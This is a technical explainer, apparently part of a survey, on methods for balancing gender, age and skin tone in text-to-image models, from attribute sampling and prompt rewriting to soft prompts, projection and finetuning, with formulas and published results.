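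share of women = ½ × f + ½ × (1 − m)

share of men = ½ × (1 − f) + ½ × m

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves f − m, so the remaining gender bias is the difference between the two rates. If the model follows "female" 90% of the time and "male" 99% of the time, women make up 45.5% of the images and men 54.5%, a gap of 0.09. The original skew of the neutral prompt affects the result only through its influence on f and m.

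Seshadri and colleagues found that 98.41% of images matched the gender stated in the caption, which suggests that the remaining gender gap can be small in versions 1.4 and 1.5. If half the captions had named women and half had named men, the gap would be at most about 0.03, even if every mismatch favored the same gender.

The gap can also be small when the model performs poorly. If the model generated the requested gender only 70% of the time for both "female" and "male", f − m would be 0, but 30% of the images would show the wrong gender. Developers should therefore report f and m for each occupation alongside the bias score, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall rates. For example, a model that often fails to generate female firefighters and male nurses when prompted for them could have equal rates overall despite a gap for both jobs.

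When the rates differ, the program can compensate by using one word more often. To reach a target share t of women, the share of prompts containing "female" should be

q = (t − (1 − m)) ÷ (f + m − 1)

With f = 0.90, m = 0.99 and t = 0.50, q is 0.55. The calculation uses the same algebra as Teo and colleagues' correction for classifier errors, except that here the errors come from the image model. The adjustment balances the totals but doesn't improve the match between any single prompt and its picture.

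### Drawing words or rotating them

A program can choose the demographic word for each prompt at random or cycle through the words in order. Random draws meet the target only on average, which is a problem in the small batches that people usually request. If the model always followed the prompt, four random draws of "female" or "male" would produce two women and two men 37.5% of the time, as calculated above for a fairness instruction. Cycling through "female", "male", "female", "male" would produce that split every time. For a target of 75% young and 25% old people, the cycle is three prompts with "young" and one with "old".

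Rotating the gender words balances the prompts exactly, but how closely the images match that balance depends on f and m. If prompts for women produce women at a rate of f = 0.90 and prompts for men produce men at a rate of m = 0.99, a rotated batch of four has two women and two men about 80% of the time, compared with 37% when the words are drawn at random.

If a program alternates "female" and "male" in step with "young" and "old", every woman will be young and every man old. To avoid this, the program can list all four combinations, use each once in shuffled order, and reshuffle the list before the next cycle.

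The program should keep a separate cycle for each occupation, because a single cycle shared by nurses and engineers could assign "female" mostly to the nurse prompts. It should also save its place between requests. If the cycle restarted at "female" with each request, every user who asked for one picture would get a woman. A service that stores nothing between requests should choose the word at random.

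In *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2024) show that DALL-E 3, OpenAI's commercial image generator, comes closer to a target gender split when a program keeps count. They had it illustrate 200 headlines about career success. Without an intervention, all but three of the pictures showed men. When the prompt offered "male" and "female" as options and let the system choose, 71% showed men. When it also asked for 50% of each, the split was 56 to 44. The DebiasPI program counts the choices and rules out any group whose quota is full, and it met the target exactly. For a target of 90% women, a run of 50 images contained 45 women and 5 men, and a separate gender classifier confirmed these counts.

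Rotation avoids a weakness of counting after the fact. DALL-E 3 could choose any group until its quota ran out, so the groups it tended to choose came early, and the last few headlines could go only to the groups left over. Anyone who stopped halfway would have a skewed set. Bonna and colleagues suggest splitting the run into smaller sets, each with its own quotas. Stable Diffusion can't choose from a list or report its choice, so an outside program has to assign the groups anyway, and it may as well do so before generation.

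A quota also cannot be met if the model doesn't generate some of the groups in it. Even with a target weighted heavily toward light skin, DALL-E 3 never produced the four palest of the ten shades on the Monk scale. That experiment had only 50 images and didn't test Stable Diffusion, but it is a reason to measure how well a model follows each group word before relying on that word.

### Steering toward a sampled word

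*Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduces Fair Diffusion, which adds the group word through guidance during denoising instead of in the user's prompt. A lookup table lists occupations and the instructions that go with them. When a prompt contains "firefighter", for instance, the program adds a term to the classifier-free guidance formula that pushes the image toward "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. The program picks the direction at random for each image, with probabilities set by the target distribution. Apart from where the word enters, this is the same as attribute sampling. No weights change, but the user needs access to the denoising steps, which a service that accepts only text doesn't offer.

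The journal version, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024), explains that the network makes a separate noise prediction for each additional text at every step. Two additional texts raise the number of predictions per step from two to four, so denoising needs roughly twice the computation.

Friedrich and colleagues tested Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with more than 150 occupations and 250 images for each. They counted an occupation as fair if women made up between 46% and 54% of the people in its images. They grouped the occupations by whether the matching training images showed mostly women or mostly men. In the original model, the median share of women was well outside the fair range for both groups. Fair Diffusion brought both medians inside it.

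Some individual occupations stayed outside the 8-point range, partly by chance. Even if every image followed a fair coin toss exactly, the share of women in 250 images would have a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, and about one occupation in five would miss the range. Alternating the direction from image to image would remove this source of error.

They argue that guidance works better than plain wording because an added word often changes the whole composition, while guidance can change the person and leave most of the picture alone. Their paired images support this. With the same seed, a firefighter's apparent gender changes, but the clothing and background stay much the same. The results also depend on the text used for guidance. "Female person" and "male person" worked better than the alternatives they tried, and instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results.

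### Leaving the wording to a language model

A lookup table handles only the cases its author thought of. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, asked four language models to analyse each prompt for likely bias and write new versions for a set of four images. The study used 41 prompts and three image generators: a fast derivative of SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and FLUX.1-dev. The table gives the published counts for job prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The last column shows how many of the 14 jobs that lean toward one gender had nobody of the other gender in their four images.

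| Author of the prompts | Women | People not labelled white | Jobs with nobody of the under-represented gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 39.0% | 25.4% | 12 of 14 |
| ChatGPT | 46.6% | 56.9% | 1 |
| Claude | 44.1% | 54.4% | 0 |
| Llama | 45.9% | 47.5% | 7 |
| Mistral | 49.1% | 56.1% | 2 |

Llama left half of the 14 jobs without anyone of the under-represented gender, while Claude left none, although Llama did slightly better on the overall share of women. The differences between ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral are too small to rank them, because with four images per job, even a perfectly balanced generator would leave about one of the 14 jobs without that gender by chance.

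Peinl attributes the better results to specific, visible descriptions. ChatGPT and Claude usually described particular people, while Llama and often Mistral only added the word "diverse". Some rewrites replaced a person with "a diverse group", which changes the number of people in the picture. A language model may therefore sample attributes or merely write a fairness instruction, and the developer has to read its output to know which.

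The language models also determined the share of each group. For doctors, they mostly specified two women and two men. For fashion models and ballet dancers, they made only one of the four male, and for soldiers, they made at most one female. Peinl finds this sensible, noting that women make up more than half of doctors in Germany but only 11% of volunteer firefighters. A developer who wants equal shares, or the shares of another country, has to specify them in the instructions to the language model. It is even safer to have a program draw the groups and use the language model only to fit the words into the sentence.

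Rewriting prompts also takes time. On the university's own system, generating four images took 14 seconds, and rewriting the prompt with the language model added about 20 seconds. A smaller language model, Phi-4, took 0.4 seconds, but it failed to predict the biases and repeatedly added "diverse representation" to prompts for pictures of one person. CLIP's limit of 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) cut off the ends of some longer prompts, which would remove any group word placed there.

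Many image services already rewrite prompts to add detail, which can make the skew worse. When Park and colleagues had a language model expand short occupation prompts into full scenes, bias generally rose across the six image models, and they found that the language model was adding demographic cues. A developer who adds group words should therefore add them before any such expansion and check that the expanded prompt still contains them.

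### Searching for keywords and settings

A prompt can also shift the demographic balance of the images without naming a group, and a program can search for such prompts. *SustainDiffusion* (d'Aloisio, Fadahunsi and colleagues, 2025) searched prompts and generation settings together on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Each candidate combined a guidance scale, a number of denoising steps, and sets of keywords for the model to include or avoid. The keywords included "award-winning" and words known to affect who appears, such as "ambitious" and "supportive".

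A genetic algorithm started with 30 random candidates and generated 20 images with each. It scored each candidate on gender bias, ethnic bias, image quality and energy use, then kept and recombined the best for 25 generations. The ethnic bias score was the gap between the most and least common of four groups, so it isn't comparable with a bias score averaged over all pairs of groups.

For the prompt "Photo portrait of a Software Engineer that codes", the average gender score fell from 1 to 0.32 and the ethnic score from 0.76 to 0.31. When the algorithm could change only the settings and not the keywords, the ethnic score fell to 0.34, but the gender score stayed at 0.97. The keywords were therefore needed to reduce the gender score but added little to the reduction in the ethnic score.

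These cuts are for a single prompt, and the algorithm selected candidates on batches of only 20 images, which favours candidates that got a lucky batch. d'Aloisio and colleagues then applied the winning candidates to 56 prompts about software engineers at work. They counted a win only when one method was better on all the measures. Against the unmodified model, the searched candidates won 21 times and lost twice. Against candidates picked at random from the same range of keywords and settings, they won 4 times and lost 15 times. Without image quality in the comparison, they won 14 times and lost 17 times. So the result of the 20-hour search did not transfer reliably even to other prompts about the same occupation.

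The same test included a fairness instruction, "such that it fairly represents different genders and ethnicities". The searched candidates beat that version on 27 prompts and the unmodified model on only 21, so the instruction seems to have brought no overall benefit. If a keyword such as "supportive" brings in more women, it does so through a stereotype, and it also specifies a manner that the user never mentioned. The word "female" is more reliable and more transparent.

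### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose a user generates four images with the prompt "a photo of a doctor treating a patient", and the target is equal numbers of women and men, and equal numbers of younger and older people.

The program first searches the prompt for an occupation or a general word for a person and finds "doctor". It then checks for anything that already specifies who the doctor is, such as a name, a pronoun, a gendered noun or a historical setting, and finds nothing. The patient is also a person, so the developer needs a rule for secondary figures. In this example, the target applies only to the doctor.

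Next, the program shuffles the four combinations of gender and age and assigns one to each image. It puts the group words directly before "doctor" and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The result in the last column of the table is invented.

| Image | Prompt sent to the model | Doctor in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A photo of an older female doctor treating a patient | Older woman |
| 2 | A photo of a younger male doctor treating a patient | Younger man |
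| 3 | A photo of a younger female doctor treating a patient | Younger man |
| 4 | A photo of an older male doctor treating a patient | Older man |

The final step is to check each picture against its prompt. The third doctor's gender doesn't match the prompt, so the batch has one woman and three men, a gap of 0.50. The program records the mismatch, because f and m should be estimated from first attempts only, and then draws the third image again with a new seed. If the model follows "female" 90% of the time, a matching picture takes 1.1 attempts on average. A limit on the number of attempts prevents an endless loop when the model cannot draw what the prompt describes.

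The check has to classify the doctor, but a classifier that labels the largest face may label the patient instead. The image model can also confuse the two. When Peinl asked for a disabled doctor in a wheelchair treating a patient, SDXL tended to put the patient in the wheelchair, although Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX did not. Redrawing also discards women whom the classifier labels as men, so the women who remain may look more conventionally feminine than the full range the model can generate.

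### Prompts that should be left alone or slip through

Detection can miss a biased prompt or match an ambiguous word. A table of occupations has no entry for "someone repairing a boiler", so that prompt keeps its original skew. "Dishwasher" was on Fair Diffusion's list, but the word also names a machine, and Stable Diffusion had trouble producing a person at all. Language models can miss biases too. Peinl found that "an emotional person" produced mostly women, but the language models failed to predict this and varied emotion, age and ethnicity instead of gender.

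Rewriting a prompt should not contradict what it already specifies or implies about a person. Adding "male" to "a pregnant doctor" or "a nun teaching a class" contradicts the user, even though neither prompt contains the word "female". Peinl tried five elaborate prompts from Civitai, a site where people share generated images with their prompts, and the language models often changed what the user had asked for. They left out a soldier's gun, and one of ChatGPT's rewrites described birds so much that SDXL drew people with birds' heads. Peinl suggests instructing the language model to leave detailed prompts as they are. A narrower rule would be to fill in only the attributes that a prompt leaves open, so that "a female engineer" could still vary in age and skin tone.

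Historical scenes are harder because a prompt can imply people's demographics without stating them. In February 2024, social media users shared pictures from Google's Gemini of Black German soldiers in the Second World War and Asian founding fathers of the United States. Gemini is not a Stable Diffusion model, and the pictures alone don't show whether altered prompts, training or something else produced them. But they show that a deployed system can add diversity where the request rules it out.

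Peinl included five prompts modelled on that episode, and the language models handled most of them correctly. However, Mistral made three of four kings of England female, and ChatGPT's prompt specified a female pope, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 rendered as a Black pope. Five prompts are too few to estimate how often such errors would happen in use. A developer can reduce the risk by having the program skip named people, offices with a known list of holders, and dated events, but this leaves some ordinary prompts unbalanced.

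### Secondary biases

Adding a word for a demographic group to a prompt can also change other things in the image. For *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), de Groote and Riccio watched ten artists use Stable Diffusion 3 to depict people they expected the model to stereotype. The researchers use the term "secondary biases" for cases where correcting one stereotype triggered another.

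One artist asked for a female AI researcher at work and kept getting polished young white women. Adding "Japanese" changed the woman, but it also replaced the bright office with one where it was dark outside, which the artist read as a stereotype of Japanese overwork. Another artist described a tired café owner in Turin and changed only the word for her appearance or origin. The "blonde" owner smiled and posed despite the word "tired", while the "Gambian" and "Latin American" owners looked serious and busy. A third artist, who kept getting muscular, bare-chested men for "a gay man", asked for other body types, but the new images contained more nudity.

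These are single pictures from sessions of at most ten images, and the artists were looking for stereotypes. A different seed could also have darkened the office, so the study shows what to look for but not how common it is. Bonna and colleagues counted a related problem in DALL-E 3. When they gave the system a list of races, or of races and genders, to choose from, 93 of 200 pictures had two panels showing a person before and after success. In 14 of these, the skin tone differed between the panels, and the successful person was always the lighter one.

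A bias score measures only how many people of each group appear, so it misses differences in how they are portrayed. A set with equal numbers of blonde and Gambian café owners would score 0 even if only the blonde owners smiled. To look for these secondary biases, a developer can generate a few hundred pairs of images, using the same seed within each pair and changing only the group word in the prompt, then have people compare the clothing, setting, expression and apparent status.

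## Training or projecting the prompt's vectors

Some attributes are hard to put into words, such as the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which have no agreed names in everyday English. Instead of rewording the prompt, a developer can work directly on the vectors that guide the denoising network. They can train new vectors and insert them among the prompt's own, or keep the prompt as it is and remove demographic information from its vectors before they reach the denoising network. Both methods leave the image model's weights unchanged.

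### A soft prompt for each group

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ITI-GEN*, used photographs instead of words to define each group. They started with a neutral prompt, "a headshot of a person", and reference images sorted by group, 25 per group by default. For each group they trained three vectors that go after the prompt's word vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 each vector holds 768 numbers, so the soft prompt for one group is 2,304 numbers.

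The training uses CLIP to compare the photos with the prompts. For gender, it works as follows:

1. Average the CLIP vectors of the women's photos and those of the men's photos, then subtract one average from the other. This gives an image direction.
2. Subtract the CLIP vector of the prompt with the men's soft prompt from that of the prompt with the women's. This gives a prompt direction.
3. Adjust the soft prompts to reduce 1 − cos(image direction, prompt direction), which is 0 when the two directions are parallel.

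Zhang and colleagues used differences between averages because a soft prompt trained to match the photos themselves learns everything in them, which they found often spoiled the generated images. Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two sets of photos have in common. A second loss term penalises a soft prompt if the cosine similarity between the extended prompt and the original drops below 0.8. Without that term, the FID rose from 60.4 to 77.8, worse than the unmodified model's 67.4.

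Training takes about five minutes on one graphics card because it never runs the denoising network. The vectors work with other prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor". To combine gender with skin tone, the program adds the two sets of vectors, so each reference photo needs a label for only one attribute.

ITI-GEN is a form of attribute sampling that uses trained vectors, called soft prompts, in place of group words. At generation, the program rotates through the soft prompts as it would through "female" and "male".

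Zhang and colleagues compared it with ordinary group words on five prompts, with 200 images per prompt for each attribute. Their score is the KL divergence from equal shares:

KL divergence = sum of p(i) × ln(K × p(i))

For two groups, the score ranges from 0 for an even split to 0.69 when only one group appears. A score of 0.343 on a single prompt would mean a split of about 89 to 11.

| Attribute | Neutral prompt | Group words | ITI-GEN |
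|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.343 | 0.00001 | 0.000002 |
| Young or old | 0.578 | 0.027 | 0.0002 |
| Pale skin or not | 0.308 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 0.375 | 0.371 | 0.0002 |

Group words had already balanced gender, so the trained vectors had almost nothing left to correct. They made a large difference for eyeglasses, and *FairQueue* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) traced this to prompts that use negation. In version 1.4, "male" and "female" each produced the right gender more than 99% of the time. "With eyeglasses" worked 97.4% of the time, but prompts for a person without eyeglasses worked only 2.4% of the time. Five of the six attributes prompted with "no" or "without" failed in this way, with success rates between 2% and 30%. Negation is rarely needed to name a demographic group, so this weakness matters less for gender or age than the table might suggest.

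The case for training vectors is stronger for skin tone. Zhang and colleagues used computer-generated faces in six skin tones as references, and the resulting images covered the tones more evenly than the original model's did. But the vectors can also capture other differences between the sets of reference images, such as clothing style, so these images can introduce secondary biases much as group words do.

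### Disturbed early steps and a later start

ITI-GEN's vectors badly degraded a moderate number of the headshots that Teo and colleagues generated with them. The degraded results included deformed faces, vague cartoons and a dog.

To find the cause, the researchers studied two attributes that words describe well, smiling and high cheekbones. Worded prompts produced these correctly about 98% of the time, so they served as a reliable reference. The direction between ITI-GEN's two soft prompts matched the direction between the two sets of photos almost perfectly, but the photo direction differed considerably from the direction between the worded prompts. The smiling and unsmiling people in the photos also differed in pose and accessories, and training probably copied those differences into the vectors. Using 2,000 photos per group instead of 200 didn't help.

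Teo and colleagues then looked at the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word or trained vector influences each region of the picture at each step. The word "smiling" mainly influenced the area around the mouth. The trained vectors influenced scattered regions, including the background, and when they were used, even "of" and "a" had an unusually strong effect.

Swapping the prompts partway through denoising showed that the trained vectors were harmful mainly in the early steps, when the overall layout forms. If the trained prompt came first and the worded prompt took over later, the picture was still spoiled. In the reverse order, the picture was sound and the trained vectors added the smile correctly.

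FairQueue, their remedy, uses the plain prompt, without any trained vectors, for the first 10 of 50 steps and ITI-GEN's prompt for the rest. Because the trained vectors then affect fewer steps, it also multiplies their cross-attention by 10. The table shows what each change contributes for smiling. Its fairness measure is the distance from equal shares, which is 0 for an even split and 0.71 when only one group appears.

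| Version | Distance from equal shares | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt throughout | 0.211 | 76.9 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.124 | 88.6 |
| ITI-GEN with stronger attention | 0.050 | 89.4 |
| ITI-GEN with a later start | 0.145 | 80.2 |
| Both (FairQueue) | 0.069 | 80.0 |

The later start restored most of the quality, and the stronger attention restored the balance. But starting more than 20% of the way through denoising made the images markedly less balanced. This timing is consistent with the frames in *LightFair*, where gender became visible only partway through.

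FairQueue helps much less with gender, because ITI-GEN's vectors did less damage there. The distance from equal shares was 0.006 with either method, and the FID improved only from 78.9 to 78.3. When people compared pairs of images, they preferred FairQueue's version 98.7% of the time for smiling but 67% for gender. The diagnosis of ITI-GEN's problem came mainly from facial expressions and features, so the problem may be smaller for someone who only wants to balance women and men.

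### Vectors that leave the group open

ITI-GEN still needs a program to choose a group for each image. Other soft prompts are meant to let the noise determine the group, so that the same vectors produce a woman with one seed and a man with another. They resemble a fairness instruction, except that training finds the vectors. Shen and colleagues used their finetuning method to train a five-vector soft prompt of this type.

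In *AITTI*, Hou, Li and Loy (2024) first tried one fixed vector for all occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The KL divergence fell from 0.44 to 0.27 across five occupations that the model mostly drew as women, but only from 0.52 to 0.41 across five that it mostly drew as men. They suspected that the vector had learned to produce more men, although that wouldn't explain why the second group improved at all. The vector also changed what the model drew for "chief".

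They therefore trained a small network that takes an occupation's word vectors and produces a vector for that occupation. They generated the training images with Stable Diffusion, 20 of women and 20 of men for each of 24 occupations. When a training image shows a female firefighter, training moves the denoising network's prediction for "a photo of a [trained vector] firefighter" closer to its prediction for "a photo of a female firefighter". When the image shows a man, the target is the prediction for "a photo of a male firefighter". The same vector can work for both because the prediction also depends on the unfinished picture, which in later steps already looks like a man or a woman.

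On 24 new occupations, with 100 images each, these adaptive vectors reduced the KL divergence for gender from 0.358 to 0.130. For a single prompt, that would be a change from about a 90/10 split to about 75/25. Bansal and colleagues' fairness instruction reached 0.167 in the same test, so it achieved most of the improvement without any training. ITI-GEN, which specifies the group for each image, reached 0.008. The adaptive vectors barely helped with age, where the divergence fell from 0.232 to 0.217. They also reduced the gender divergence less on Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 0.417 to 0.307.

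### Removing the direction that separates groups

Projection uses the text encoder's vectors for group words to find a direction that represents gender, then removes that direction from every prompt's vectors. It requires no photographs or training run.

Suppose a prompt's vector had only two coordinates, one for medical content and one for gender, with positive gender values on the male side. Let "man" be (1, 2) and "woman" be (1, −2). Their difference is (0, 4), and dividing it by its length gives the unit vector u = (0, 1). Projection subtracts from a vector z the part that lies along u:

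projected z = z − (u · z)u

If "doctor" is (5, 2.5), then u · z is 2.5 and the projected vector is (5, 0). The projection removes the lean toward men without changing the medical content.

The result is worse if the group words also differ in some other way. Suppose "man" is (3, 2) and "woman" is (0, −2), because the text encoder associates men more strongly with medicine. The difference is now (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8) and u · z is 5 for "doctor". The projected vector is (5, 2.5) − (3, 4) = (2, −1.5). The projection has removed more than half of the medical content and moved the gender coordinate past zero to the female side.

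Real prompt vectors have hundreds of coordinates, and none of them stands for gender alone, so some error of this kind is likely. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, designed a method known as debiasVL to reduce it. They put the vectors of prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" in the columns of a matrix A and removed all the directions those columns span:

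P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

They then calibrated this matrix with pairs of prompts that should mean the same once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". If zᵢ and zⱼ are the vectors of such a pair, and S is the set of pairs, the calibrated matrix is

P = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) × sum of (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

The added factor shrinks whatever distinguishes the two members of a pair. If every pair differed by the same vector of length s, the factor would multiply the part of a prompt's vectors along that direction by 1/(1 + λs²). With λ = 500 and s = 0.3, about 2% of that part would remain. Using many occupations makes the result less dependent on a few group words. The formula gives the matrix directly, so a developer computes it once and multiplies each prompt's vectors by it.

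The calibration also makes "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" almost the same vector, so a user who asks for a female doctor may no longer get one. A program that uses projection should not apply it to prompts that already name a group.

### Why removing gender need not balance it

A prompt vector without a gender component doesn't make the denoising network draw women half the time. The network still draws a person, and it may default to one group.

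The two-coordinate example can show this with invented numbers. Suppose the noise adds a random number from a standard normal distribution to the gender coordinate, and the picture shows a man whenever the sum is above −2. The low cut-off represents a model that draws men unless the prompt suggests otherwise.

| Prompt | Original vector | Men before | Projected vector | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
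| Doctor | (5, 2.5) | 100% | (5, 0) | 98% |
| Teacher | (3, −2) | 50% | (3, 0) | 98% |
| Nurse | (4, −4) | 2% | (4, 0) | 98% |

The average bias score rises from 0.65 to 0.95, even though the projection worked perfectly, because it removed the female associations that had been offsetting the male default for teachers and nurses. To balance the images, the projection would have to move every gender coordinate to −2, a value that can't be determined from the text encoder's vectors.

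Shen and colleagues saw increases of this size when they retested debiasVL. They varied the model, the wording of the prompt and the number of occupations used to compute the matrix, then measured the gender bias score on 50 other occupations.

| Model | Prompt | Original model | Matrix from 80 occupations | Matrix from 1,000 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | "A photo of a [occupation]." | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
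| 2.1 | "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person" | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | "A photo of a [occupation]." | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person" | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Chuang and colleagues developed the method on version 2.1 with 80 occupations, where it helped with both prompts, though a score of 0.49 still corresponds to a split of about 75 to 25. On version 1.5, the larger matrix gave either the best score in the table or nearly the worst, depending only on the prompt's wording. A score of 0.98 means that the images for almost every occupation showed a single gender. The average doesn't indicate which gender, but a model that defaulted to the same gender across occupations would produce such a score.

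Using more occupations didn't reliably help. It made one failing setting work on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it made another on version 2.1 worse than no intervention. Developers therefore can't assume a result will hold for a different model or template, and have to measure the bias again after each change.

### Projection with noise in FairImagen

Fu and colleagues built FairImagen for Stable Diffusion 3 and added a step that pushes each image back toward a demographic group. The method starts from a small set of example prompts with group labels, such as "a lady playing computer" and "an Asian man holding a phone".

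The first step is fair principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, keeps those and discards the rest. The fair version also penalises directions that reveal the group. It chooses a matrix P, whose columns are the directions to keep, to minimise

−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

Here Σ describes how the example vectors vary, and each row of B points toward one group's average. The first term rewards keeping variation, and the second penalises keeping group information. The program then replaces each prompt vector z with PPᵀz. Fu and colleagues tried keeping between 200 and 2,000 directions. Keeping fewer tended to give more balanced images that matched their prompts less well.

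The second step adds noise along the group directions:

new vector = projected vector + ε × δ × ν

ν is the difference between a group's average vector and the overall average. The program draws δ at random from the positions of that group's example prompts along ν, and the developer sets the strength ε.

Without this noise, the projected vector can lie between the groups, and the generated face can look like a mix of them. Fu and colleagues describe men who look feminine, and they show a firefighter who is clean-shaven and rather neutral without the noise but bearded with it. That is only one pair of images, but their measurements also show that the direction of the noise matters. On their fairness score, where 1 is an even split, noise along the group directions reached 0.455 for gender, while noise in random directions reached 0.167. Both are well below the score of about 0.77 expected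 of a balanced model.

The noise puts back some of the gender information that the projection removed, and the amount varies from image to image. This works like attribute sampling, with vectors in place of words. When Fu and colleagues increased the push in the female direction, the firefighters changed from mostly men to mostly women, but the change began at a push somewhat above zero. They attribute this offset to the prompts used to build the projection, because most of the examples in them were male. A male default in the denoising network, like the one in the invented example above, would have the same effect.

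In its third step, FairImagen handles gender and race together by treating each combination, such as Asian women or Black men, as its own group and computing a single projection for all of them. Projecting out gender and then race separately removes information twice and can damage the prompt's meaning. In a separate test, the single projection scored much better on gender fairness than two projections in a row (0.43 versus 0.11) and slightly worse on race (0.33 versus 0.35).

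Fu and colleagues also tried prompts that imply a man, including "the Pope" and "the King of France", and FairImagen still generated mostly men. They conclude that it follows the context of a prompt. But a model that generates men by default would give the same result, so prompts that imply a woman would be more informative. In their wider comparison, FairImagen balanced gender better than the other methods that edit vectors, but not as well as adding group words to the prompt.

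### Fair Mapping and the border with finetuning

Fair Mapping, which Li and coauthors proposed in 2023, trains a small added network to change the text encoder's output. As Hou and colleagues describe it, the network moves a neutral prompt's vectors to a point equally far from those of all the group prompts, such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". They object that a point midway between two groups doesn't make the two equally likely to appear, a weakness that projection shares.

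In their retest on version 1.5, Fair Mapping reduced the KL divergence for gender from 0.358 to 0.117, slightly lower than AITTI's 0.130, but raised it for age from 0.232 to 0.382. Images also matched their prompts less closely. CLIP similarity fell from 0.282 to 0.234 in the gender test, and some images, such as those of flight attendants, no longer fitted the occupation.

Hou and colleagues classify Fair Mapping as prompt tuning, while Fu and colleagues classify it as finetuning. It leaves every original weight unchanged, and a developer can restore the old behaviour by removing the added network. But it requires a training run, and every prompt then passes through the added network, which works much like a new final layer of the text encoder.

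For a linear change to the vectors, the distinction can disappear altogether. In versions 1.4 to 2.1, the text reaches the denoising network only through cross-attention, where matrices in the network multiply the prompt's vectors. If W is one of these matrices, c is a prompt vector and P is a projection, then

W(Pc) = (WP)c

A developer can edit the prompt's vectors by multiplying each one by P before it enters the network, or make a closed-form edit to the weights by replacing every such W with WP. The two methods produce the same images as long as the first also projects the vectors of the empty prompt used for guidance.

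## Finetuning on balanced images

The simplest way to change a model's weights is to continue its original training on images with a different mix of people. If half the pictures captioned "a doctor" show women, the denoising network can predict the added noise well only by treating women and men as equally likely. A prompt that names no demographic group should then produce the new mix without an extra program.

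### Building the training set

Esposito and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL under the name diversity finetuning. They worked in this order:

1. Write prompts that cross occupations with groups. Their template had slots for shot type, age, ethnicity, gender, profession, clothing and location. With 57 ethnicities and 170 professions, it allows more than a million combinations.
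2. Vary the wording. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the prompts to change the background, scene and camera position. This gave about 89,000 prompts, split almost evenly between women and men, with only 596 for non-binary people.
3. Generate one image per prompt with SDXL.
4. Caption each image with its prompt, either complete or without the ethnicity and gender words.
5. Finetune. Version 1.5 trained for 3,000 steps and SDXL for 5,000, enough for roughly one pass through the images.
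6. Test with 340 neutral prompts and ten seeds each.

Generating the images in step 3 is a form of attribute sampling, done once to make training data instead of at every request. It works even though SDXL is skewed, because SDXL usually depicts a demographic group when the prompt names it. The finetuned models pick up SDXL's faults. Some of their pictures have a waxy finish, and in others a property of one object spreads to another.

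### Whether captions should name the group

Esposito and colleagues trained each model twice on the same 89,000 images, once with each kind of caption.

| Model | Captions | Women | Women ÷ men | Light / medium / dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Original model | 31% | 0.45 | 81% / 2% / 18% |
| 1.5 | With group words | 47% | 0.89 | 57% / 12% / 32% |
| 1.5 | Without group words | 61% | 1.57 | 61% / 21% / 18% |
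| SDXL | Original model | 32% | 0.46 | 91% / 1% / 8% |
| SDXL | With group words | 31% | 0.45 | 85% / 2% / 14% |
| SDXL | Without group words | 38% | 0.61 | 74% / 14% / 12% |

Captions without group words are likely to have more effect, because captioning a picture of a female engineer "an engineer" changes what the model generates for the neutral prompt. Captioning it "a female engineer" mostly retrains the model on a prompt that already worked.

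The gender results fit this explanation. Without group words, the share of women rose by 30 points in version 1.5 and 6 points in SDXL. With them, it rose by 16 points in version 1.5 and didn't improve in SDXL. But the 30-point rise overshot an even split, although only half the training prompts asked for women, so leaving the words out strengthened the effect of training without making it more accurate. Esposito and colleagues don't explain why the two models responded so differently, and with one training run per setting, some of the difference could be chance.

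The results for skin tone are less clear. In version 1.5, finetuning with captions that included demographic group words raised the share of dark skin, while finetuning with captions without them raised only the share of medium skin. The results are also uncertain because the labels came from BLIP-2, which often misjudged skin tone.

### Which images to include

In a second test, Esposito and colleagues used BLIP-2 to sort training images into three skin tones. They then finetuned version 1.5 on each tone separately and on all three together, using captions without group words.

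| Training images | Light | Medium | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| 11,900 light | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| 11,900 medium | 66% | 32% | 1% |
| 11,900 dark | 13% | 6% | 81% |
| 35,600 balanced | 39% | 26% | 34% |
| All 89,000 | 61% | 21% | 18% |

The balanced set did better than the full set, even though it had less than half as many images. Crossing 57 ethnicities in the prompts evidently didn't guarantee an even spread of skin tones in the images. A developer should therefore count how many people of each skin tone appear in the images before training on them.

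The model trained only on "medium" images still generated mostly light-skinned people. One possible reason is that BLIP-2 both sorted the training images and scored the results, so its mistakes affected both the training data and the scores.

The balanced set also gives stronger evidence that finetuning reduces skin-tone bias more when the captions omit group words. The original SDXL drew 0.08 dark-skinned people for every light-skinned one. Finetuning on the balanced images raised this ratio to 0.19 with group words in the captions and to 0.86 without them. The paper labels both of the corresponding results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 "without", so they can't confirm the effect in that model.

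### What the pooled shares hide

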